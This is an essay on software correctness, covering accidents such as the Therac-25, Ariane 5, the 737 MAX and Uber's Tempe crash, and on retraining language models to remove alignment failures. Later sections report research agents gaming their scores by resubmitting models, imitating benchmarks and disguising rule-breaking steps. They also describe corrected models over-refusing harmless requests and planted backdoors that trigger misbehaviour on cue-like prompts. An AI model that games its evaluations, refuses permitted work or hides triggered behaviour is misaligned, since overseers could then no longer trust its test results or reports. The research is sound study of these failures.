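Much AI-written code still comes without proof of correctness, including some of the software that verifies other software. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition, was written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 over two months, under the direction of two researchers at Stony Brook University. It settled 3,108 tasks, and Ladner and colleagues recorded no incorrect results. That is an impressive test record, but nobody has proved that Vibecheck itself is correct.

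Proving that the code an AI system writes is correct also doesn't prove that the system itself will behave safely. A coding assistant may write a verified sorting program and, in the same session, delete a customer's files or send a password to a stranger. No proof covers the billions of weights that produce the assistant's next action.

Engineers can still use verified code to limit an unverified model. The travel agency could ask an AI system to write its payment software, with a proof that no refund exceeds €100 and no booking is refunded more than once. Both limits would hold whatever the refund assistant requested, as long as the hardware worked and all payments went through that software. The assistant could still wrongly tell a customer that she doesn't need a visa.

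## What accident investigations found

Software tests and proofs check properties that someone thought of in advance, whereas accident investigators start with an injured patient or a wrecked aircraft and trace the causes. Sometimes they find a coding error that a better test would have caught, and sometimes they find that the program did exactly what its designers had asked for.

### The Therac-25

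Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with radiation, and installed 11 of them in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and three died as a result. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner pieced together the fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits, letters and government files.

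The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it needed a beam about 100 times as strong, which passed through a metal target and a filter on a rotating turntable. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it reached the patient at nearly full strength. The older Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

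One programmer wrote that software over several years, partly from older code. An FDA reviewer found an apparent lack of any documented specification or software test plan, so it is hard to say whether the software met its specification. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that it had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, but explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out any remaining programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them.

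On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The program was setting magnets during that time, and because of a coding mistake it checked for changes only at the start. The turntable moved to the position for electrons, but the beam kept its settings for X-rays.

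The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. Such interruptions were common and had always been harmless, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the beam came on again. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and couldn't reproduce the malfunction. The clinic put it back into service on 7 April, and four days later the same operator made the same correction with another patient, who died within three weeks. This time she remembered exactly what she had typed. Leveson and Turner report that she and the hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, eventually found that the overdose occurred only if they edited quickly. An AECL engineer couldn't reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

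The clinic had treated more than 500 patients before the first accident. By the 3/n rule, that record supports only the claim that fewer than about one patient in 170 will receive an overdose.

### Repairing the Therac-25

AECL had already repaired the machine once, but had probably fixed the wrong fault. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers suspected a faulty switch. They couldn't reproduce that failure either, but they changed the switch system and claimed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. In September they modified the machine in Yakima, Washington. In December a patient there developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Their physicist later wrote that they hadn't believed the machine could be at fault after such an improvement in safety.

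After the Tyler accidents, AECL told users to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape its contacts open. It also began to correct the software. Then, in January 1987, a second patient in Yakima received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

A different coding fault caused the accident. While an operator set up a treatment, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable unless the counter was at zero. The counter's maximum was 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment. If the additions were evenly spaced, a tester pressing the button at random would have hit the fault about once in 256 tries, and would have needed almost 800 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it.

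AECL called the fix simple, since the program would just set the counter to a fixed value instead of adding to it. But an FDA official wrote in an internal memo that he doubted the software was free of other faults that could cause serious injury, and the agency insisted on hardware safeguards. The final repairs included a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse and an independent sensor for the turntable's position. Leveson and Turner recount that Ed Miller of the FDA later said he couldn't be certain all the dangerous software problems were gone, but was confident the new safeguards would prevent catastrophic results.

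The Therac-20 provides good evidence that safety depends on more than removing software bugs. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students started using the machine. He traced the problem to unusual ways of editing the settings, and found the same bug that had killed the Therac-25 patients in Tyler, Texas. On the Therac-20 the bug was only a nuisance, because protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

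Leveson and Turner place less weight on the coding errors than on the decision to rely on software for safety, which is a design fault. They also consider the Therac-25 unusual in having coding errors, since they think most computer-related accidents come from flawed requirements. The case seems to conflict with Leveson's later recollection that no accident she had seen came from wrongly implementing sound requirements. She could reply that AECL's requirements were far from complete, but most people would call an overflowing counter a bug.

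The causes of three of the six Therac-25 overdoses remain uncertain. The habit of replacing hardware safeguards with software persists. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to two identical units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

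Part of that software aligned the units before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so engineers could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they didn't want to change software that worked.

Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the alignment program tried to convert a number related to that speed into a 16-bit integer, but the number was larger than the maximum of 32,767. The specification required a unit to report any such error and shut down its processor, so the backup unit shut down, followed a fraction of a second later by the active one. The active unit also sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data.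 The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke apart.

The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that the values could never grow too large, which was true for Ariane 4.

The supplier had followed its specification, which required the shutdown. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of that specification. The board blamed "specification and design errors". The backup also failed because it ran the same software. The designers had planned for random hardware failures, in which one unit breaks while the other keeps working.

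This accident also supports the case for testing. Nobody had tested the units with Ariane 5's trajectory, and simulations of the whole flight used a software substitute for them. Engineers had planned to include the real units but dropped the plan in 1992. After the accident, a simulation with the actual trajectory reproduced the failure. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, a similar test on the ground would have exposed the problem before launch. Nobody ran one mainly because the specification didn't include the trajectory.

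The board recommended adding the trajectory to the specification and the test requirements, and testing the complete system with as much real equipment as possible. It also recommended that the units keep sending their best available data after an error, and that the alignment function be switched off at lift-off. Switching it off would have saved the rocket even if nobody had found the unprotected conversion.

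### Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations, and its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS worked. When the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS moved the tail surface to push the nose down if one of the aircraft's two sensors indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The pilots could reverse the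 movement with a switch, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully countered it until the last few times. On the Ethiopian flight, the sensors differed by 59 degrees. MCAS responded to the false readings largely as Boeing had designed it to, and the investigators did not trace either crash to a coding mistake.

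Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. It classified the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to recognise the tail surface's movement and stop it. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would. But the test didn't simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The pilots in the simulator therefore had an easier task than the crews of the two flights.

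Boeing's assumption had some basis, because a different crew had faced the same false readings on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, eventually switched off the electric control of the tail surface and landed safely. But the NTSB found that the crews on all three flights responded differently from what Boeing had assumed. Indonesia's investigators also criticised the reliance on a single sensor. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, they found that Boeing had followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, and that the Lion Air pilots took longer.

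The US Federal Aviation Administration issued an emergency directive after the first crash and prohibited flights after the second (FAA, 2021). The directive reminded pilots how to switch off the electric control of the tail surface. Flight data suggest that the Ethiopian crew switched it off, but they still had to pull continuously on the controls to fly level. They later seem to have switched the electric control back on, and MCAS activated again.

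Boeing eventually changed the software so that MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the tail surface further than pilots can counter with the control column. Programmers made these changes to implement a new specification, which testing the old program against the old specification could not have produced.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

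On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike the systems above, which had not learned anything from data, the car relied partly on machine learning to recognise what was around it. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing, and a test operator was sitting behind the wheel.

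The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash found that the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and changed its classification several times. After each change it ignored her previous positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians who crossed the road outside a crosswalk.

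The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact but didn't brake. Its designers had added a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. They had also designed the car to brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, leaving any further action to the operator. She had been watching a programme on her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

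Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, to stop the two from interfering with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash, the Volvo braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The delay and the limit on braking were design decisions, so the braking software worked as intended. The changing classifications are harder to categorize as either bugs or design decisions. A trained classifier made the mistakes, and nobody could have written down the correct label for every combination of sensor readings. But the system ignored Herzberg's previous positions because of how engineers chose to use those labels, and they could change that without a better classifier.

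Uber was still testing the system when it killed the pedestrian. Its cars had been in 37 crashes during the previous 18 months, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car, so Uber could learn little from them about how the system would respond to a pedestrian in the dark. The operator was supposed to prevent harm while Uber looked for faults, but Uber had cut the crew from two to one a few months earlier and did little to check that operators were watching the road.

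After the crash, Uber removed the delay and allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable collision. It also made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, left Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and put a second person back in the car.

### Which fault was decisive?

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision among the contributing factors. An engineer might have started with the braking delay. One rough way to compare such judgements is to ask which single change would have prevented the harm, but in each of these cases any one of several changes would have prevented it.

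| Case | Change to the code | Change to the specification or design | Change in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Correct the timing and counter errors | Keep the hardware safeguards | Stop treatments after the first unexplained burns |
| Ariane 5 | Protect one number conversion | Switch off the alignment function at lift-off | None found |
| 737 MAX | None found | Compare the two sensors and limit MCAS | Repair the faulty sensor |
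| Tempe | Possibly a better classifier | Remove the delay and keep the object's history | Keep an attentive operator |

Ordinary debugging would have saved the patients in Tyler if AECL's testers had typed fast enough to trigger the bug, and the second patient in Yakima if they had pressed the right button at the right moment. It might have saved Ariane 5, but only if someone had checked the code against a trajectory that the specification left out. It would not have prevented the 346 deaths on the two 737 MAX flights.

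A change to the specification or design would have helped in every case, and such changes often protect against faults that nobody has found. For example, the circuit that AECL added to the Therac-25 cuts off an excessive pulse whatever caused it. This is a reason to classify the decisive fault as a design fault for the Therac-25 and the Tempe car, and as a specification fault for Ariane 5 and the MAX. But the classification is a judgement, and someone studying how programmers make mistakes could reasonably put the Therac-25 under coding.

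### Where rigorous fault removal has worked

Civil aviation has a much better record than the MAX alone would suggest. Developers of airliner software follow DO-178, a standard first published in 1982 that requires more checking when the consequences of failure are worse. At the strictest level, they trace every requirement to code and tests, and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Investigators do not appear to have traced any fatal airliner crash to certified software that failed to meet its requirements.

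In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 climbed steeply near Perth after a software error, which tests before certification had missed, allowed a unit to use data from an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. Nobody was hurt. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched down without a command from its pilots, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers. One unit had started sending false spikes in its data. The flight computers ignored a spike for 1.2 seconds but could accept a second one that arrived just as that interval ended.

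The Australian Transport Safety Bureau treated the A330's problem as a design limitation in the algorithm. It knew of no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. One event in 28 million hours is enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, only that such events happen less than about once in six million hours. The usual target for catastrophic failures is once in a billion hours. The A330 event was not catastrophic, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that even a huge fleet flies far too few hours to confirm that target.

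DO-178 also can't correct a mistake in the software's requirements. The amount of checking depends on how severe the developers think a failure would be, so if they underestimate a hazard, as Boeing did with MCAS, the standard may require less checking.

The Space Shuttle's main flight software is the other famous success. Charles Fishman reported in *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996), a Fast Company article, that the last three versions, each about 420,000 lines long, had one known error apiece. The last 11 versions had 17 errors in total, compared with his estimate of about 5,000 for comparable commercial software. The group that wrote the software found 85% of its errors before formal testing began, largely by having people read the code and its specifications closely. For each error, the group also looked for the weakness in its process that had let the error through.

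This took about 260 people and $35 million a year, or more than $80 per line of code. The program also changed slowly, and people could read it, unlike a language model's weights.

Testing did not catch every bug in the Shuttle's software. In April 1981, a timing fault stopped the backup computer from synchronising with the main ones and delayed the first launch by two days. Engineers later estimated that the fault had about a one in 67 chance of appearing each time the system started, so testers would have needed about 200 starts for a 95% chance of seeing it. In 1992, a rounding problem prevented a program from calculating a manoeuvre to meet a satellite, and the astronauts and ground staff had to work around it.

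The Shuttle also had a backup program, written separately, in case all four main computers failed together. It never had to take over in flight, which suggests that the software's reliability came mostly from fault removal. Even so, 14 astronauts died in the Challenger and Columbia disasters. A leaking booster seal destroyed Challenger, and a piece of foam fatally damaged Columbia's wing. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger disaster, praised the software group's checking but criticised how NASA judged the risks of its boosters and engines.

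### What case reports cannot show

The four accidents show that software can meet its specification and still contribute to deaths. They don't show how often this happens, because investigators choose cases where something went wrong, and their reports don't count comparable systems that ran without trouble. Harmless faults are also easy to miss. If Borger had simply replaced the fuses, nobody would have known that the Therac-20 contained the Tyler bug.

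Famous accidents are probably unusual ones. They killed people or destroyed something expensive, and someone could explain what had happened. An AI system that gives thousands of people slightly bad medical advice might do more harm without prompting an investigation.

Investigators' duties also affect which causes they emphasise. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) describes Indonesian findings that cited design flaws as well as poor training and maintenance. The NTSB's recommendations on the MAX dealt with the assumptions behind the aircraft's certification. The agency's chairman stressed that they did not analyse the pilots' actions. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, warns in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that its reports cover only matters of safety significance and may mislead anyone who uses them for another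 purpose, which would include counting faults by phase.

Hindsight also makes the decisive fault look easier to find than it was. The Ariane 5 investigators knew which variable to examine and which trajectory to simulate because the accident had already happened. The reviewers before the accident had thousands of potential problems to deal with, and the inquiry board acknowledged that they had dealt with them successfully. They could not have known that the fault that mattered would be in a function the rocket didn't need.

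## What happens when developers correct a trained model

After an accident, engineers can change a line of code, a specification or a circuit in a conventional system, but developers who want to change how a language model behaves usually have to train it again.

Suppose the travel agency wants its assistant to stop agreeing with customers who are wrong about visa rules. The developers first write 500 test conversations in which a customer insists on something false, and find that the assistant agrees in 200 of them. They then retrain the model, either adding examples of polite disagreement or changing what earns a reward. They test it again on 500 new conversations, in case it has merely learned the answers to the old ones. If it now agrees in 20, the rate has fallen from 40% to 4%. Last, they check whether retraining caused other problems. The assistant may have become worse at handling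 refunds, or it may now contradict customers who are right.

A programmer who fixes a currency bug in the refund code also reruns the failed test and then runs regression tests. But her test now passes, and she knows why. The agency's developers know only that the failure rate has dropped, and their assistant still gives way in one test conversation out of 25.

The checks for damage differ too. The programmer can see which other parts of the program use the lines she changed, but retraining can change a model's answers on any subject, so the developers have to guess where to look. They are also comparing success rates, which makes small losses hard to detect. If the assistant handled 180 of 200 refund requests correctly before retraining and 172 afterwards, the difference could easily be due to chance.

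### Automating the repair

Researchers have begun to automate this whole loop with AI agents. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from one example of bad behaviour. The agent writes variations on the example to see how far the problem extends, and sets some kinds of variation aside for testing. It then trains the model on the rest, mixed with harmless requests and ordinary training examples, and adjusts the mixture after each round. The researchers aimed for a failure rate below 5%, with a loss of no more than 1% on tests of general ability.

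One of the problems was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. After training, the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with mistaken users in 5.3% of the cases the agent had set aside for testing. On a sycophancy test written by other researchers, its rate fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure sycophancy differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer who saw only the agent's own test would think the problem was almost solved.

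How well the repair worked also depended heavily on the model. When Zhang and colleagues applied the training settings they had chosen for Qwen to another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, its score on a difficult knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%. To avoid this, the agent used 85% of Llama's training budget on ordinary examples, and the failure rate fell by little more than 2%.

### Ten failures and 1,601 attempts

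A much larger study followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten alignment failures, or ways a model's behaviour departs from what people want. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a program to carry it out. Another model checked that the program didn't use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received its scores and tried again.

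Three to five benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, measured each failure. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, its overall score is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, so an agent can't win by mastering only an easy test.

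| Failure | Unwanted behaviour | Gap closed | Size of larger model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | Stating under pressure what contradicts the model's own answer elsewhere | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | 79% | 2 times |
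| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for unneeded advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
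| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | Giving way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2 times |

All ten failures became less common on the benchmarks, but none disappeared. For sycophancy, most of the gap remained. Even a perfect score would have been only modest evidence of safety, because the benchmarks averaged about 200 examples each. By the 3/n rule, 200 answers without a failure support only the claim that the model fails at most 1.5% of the time.

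### Tests the agents never saw

For each failure, Chen and colleagues withheld one benchmark from the agents. Some withheld benchmarks differed considerably from the tests the agents were working on. For prompt injection, for example, the agents improved scores on text tasks, while the withheld benchmark had the model use software tools. The top method beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark for all ten failures.

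The corrections carried over to withheld benchmarks, which is evidence that retraining can do more than teach a model the answers to a test. However, each withheld benchmark had to involve the same mechanism as the others, so the results show that the corrections reached new examples of the same problem. The benchmarks weren't meant to test whether the corrections reached related problems. A model that lies under pressure, for example, has a different problem from one that lies because someone instructs it to, and a correction for one may not help with the other.

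The methods also worked on larger models, between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size of the originals. The largest had 14 billion weights. The researchers trained each larger model separately, so the result shows that the recipe works at more than one size.

A third check used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a situation and tries to draw bad behaviour out of another over several turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this testing and also scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The corrected models got safer scores than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length.

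The size of the improvement varied, though. In three-turn audits, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but the score for deception fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7. If 1 is a perfect audit score, the deception method closed about 28% of the gap to perfect in the audit, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. A mid-ranked deception method did as well in the audit as the top-ranked one. Another, ranked near the bottom, slightly improved the benchmark scores but made the model more deceptive in the audit than it was before training.

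Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they can't tell whether the benefits really level off. But a developer who reported only the benchmark result for deception would have greatly overstated the improvement the audit found.

### People against agents

The study also collected 30 ideas from a group of 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. All the researchers had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. For all seven failures, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea.

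In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the agents' methods closed 85% of the deception gap on average across several runs, while the human ideas closed 20% on average. This exaggerates the difference because it compares the best methods from long searches with the average of six human ideas. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method for deception did 20% better than the best human proposal.

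Another advantage was that the agents could see their scores and try again, roughly 150 times per failure, whereas the people never saw a result. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher, and this difference may matter more than which of them won. The case for bug removal is now stronger for failures that have good tests, because developers can search for a correction quickly and cheaply.

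The method also showed promise on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its usual alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten failures, so the two versions may differ in ways it didn't measure.

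### What the score leaves out

Chen and colleagues also had agents work on only one benchmark. In one trial, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on the prompt-injection benchmark it was aimed at. On two related benchmarks it closed 2% and −12%, so it made the model worse on the second. Yet it closed 69% on the withheld benchmark with software tools. The first score alone would not have shown which of the other three would improve.

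The researchers repeated the experiment with three jailbreak benchmarks and found almost no average benefit on the benchmarks that each team hadn't seen. Many methods raised their scores by making the model refuse more. On one benchmark, the methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 95% of the gap, while those that passed closed 43%. One model became so cautious that it complied with only 6% of harmless requests. It met the requirement to refuse harmful requests but was nearly useless, because complying with harmless ones was a separate requirement that the developers had to think of themselves.

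Refusal again limited the corrections when agents spent a week correcting ten failures at once in models with 32 and 72 billion weights. On a combined score, the best acceptable version of the smaller model closed 22% of the gap. Another version closed 48% but refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 versions the checks rejected, 69 failed on refusal. Correcting one failure rarely interfered with correcting another, and about a third of the versions improved on all ten.

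The checks for lost ability were less sensitive. They covered general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected a method only if the loss was too large to be due to chance. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a loss usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell after all ten corrections. For five of the failures they fell by 9.5 to 12 points, but these corrections still passed. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse in the model's abilities but doesn't certify that they are unchanged. Anthropic, however, says in its summary that the agents found their fixes "without degrading capabilities".

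When success depends on a score, agents may also try to raise the score without improving the model. Monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26, an agent resubmitted the same model so that chance might give it a higher score. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a step that broke the rules. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection.

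### Corrections that depend on the prompt

A correction may also work in tests but fail in use because the inputs differ. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues reported that they had deliberately trained models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared in the prompt, and that this behaviour persisted through later safety training.

Since the researchers had put the behaviour there on purpose, critics could ask whether anything similar would arise by accident. Jan Betley and colleagues came closer to showing that it could in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the earlier team trained a model to write computer code with security holes. Although the new training data contained only code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour to unrelated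 subjects emergent misalignment.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) later repeated the experiment with 240 test questions instead of the original eight, and analysed more than a million answers. The effect appeared again in OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently. It also emerged late in training, which suggests developers could avoid some of it by stopping earlier.

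*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes this to patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to different characters, including a "toxic persona". Narrow training on bad examples strengthened such patterns, and the character then affected answers across subjects. Further training on a small amount of harmless data reversed the misalignment. The toxic pattern sometimes appeared before the model's test answers showed a problem, so looking for it is closer to diagnosis than asking more test questions is.

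Dubiński and colleagues then examined whether such remedies remove the fault. In the test most like a bug fix, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 first on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The corrected models could pass the standard questions but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the coding tasks from the first round of training.

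Another experiment mixed good and bad examples from the start. Researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave some when the same questions had a fishing or maritime theme, at a rate of 8.7% for one question. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions but 22% of the time when prompts resembled the coding tasks.

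These models are like Ladkin and Littlewood's program with a hidden maintenance mode. Testers can ask thousands of ordinary questions without learning anything about how a model responds to the inputs that trigger its hidden behavior.

Dubiński and colleagues also tried labelling the bad behaviour as acceptable during training, so that the model would be less likely to treat it as normal elsewhere. Developers already use this technique on commercial models. The bad behaviour again disappeared in standard tests but still occurred when prompts resembled the label.

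The corrections often eliminated misbehaviour on ordinary prompts and made it less frequent even when the cues were present. The experiments were small and artificial, and the researchers knew which cues to try because they had planted the bad data. A developer who doesn't know that a few bad examples have slipped into a huge training set has no obvious reason to test the cues that trigger misbehaviour, such as questions about fish.

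### Side effects of harmless training

Training can also introduce new faults when inspecting every example would reveal nothing wrong. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers trained models on examples that were all appropriate in their own setting, then tested them in settings where the same behaviour was inappropriate. Depending on the model, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51% on questions of gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 12–31% on privacy.

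Correcting one failure in a model can weaken its defence against another. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that training a model to hallucinate less can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. The paper attributes this to some of the model's attention heads, the parts that pass information between words, being involved in both hallucination and refusal, so training that reduces their activity affects both. The researchers had to discover this connection by experiment, whereas a programmer changing a shared component in ordinary software could look up what else depended on it.

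Later training may also undo a correction. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examined an extra stage of alignment training between pre-training and post-training. This stage improved behaviour under favourable conditions, but the benefits didn't consistently extend to behaviour the researchers hadn't demonstrated, and small amounts of conflicting data in later training could override them. The experiments used few families of models and mostly a single, fairly simple setting, so the results may not apply to other methods. The large study of automated researchers didn't test whether its corrections survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

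### When good behaviour carries over

If the effects of narrow training on bad behaviour can spread, perhaps the effects of training on good behaviour can too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with realistic conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They gave a second model the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

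The first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other people had built independently, and it averaged 9.1 percentage points better across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on three.

In a stricter test, all the new training conversations were about health. The model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, a large improvement but still far from perfect. Overlap between the topics of the training and the tests can't easily explain these results.

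The improvement was also fairly durable. When Jagadeesh and colleagues later trained the models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, the model with the extra training deteriorated less. They say more work is needed to find out why.

This is the best evidence here that a correction can reduce failures its developers didn't train against. The correction also resembles fault prevention more than fault removal, since the researchers weren't repairing particular bad answers. But all 53 evaluations measured failures that somebody had already thought of. The three significant losses also show that even a change that helps overall needs checking.

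### From known requirements to unknown ones

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats the remaining problem mathematically. Ordinary learning theory studies how many examples a program needs before it will probably do well on new ones. The paper extends this question to requirements, studying when a model that meets some of the requirements in a family will probably meet the others. Each requirement has a way of scoring answers, a distribution of inputs and a limit on acceptable error.

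Suppose there were a complete list of everything people require of a model, and developers drew ten requirements from it at random after finishing their corrections. If the model met all ten, they could claim with 95% confidence that it violates no more than about 26% of the list. By the 3/n calculation, they would have to draw about 300 requirements and find no violation to lower that limit to 1%.

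Nobody has such a list, and developers don't choose their tests at random. Chen and colleagues chose failures that other researchers had studied widely, and models with much room for improvement. They acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark because they are too new or too rare, and an agent can't train against a failure that nobody measures. The guarantees in *Alignment via Generalization* depend on how well the family of requirements represents what people want, and on assumptions that connect the tested requirements to the untested ones.

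Jagadeesh and colleagues measured how closely the results of many alignment evaluations were related across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.11, where 1 means that they put the models in the same order and 0 means no relation. Some groups of evaluations were more closely related, but in general, knowing that one model is less sycophantic than another does little to predict which is more likely to cheat on a coding task.

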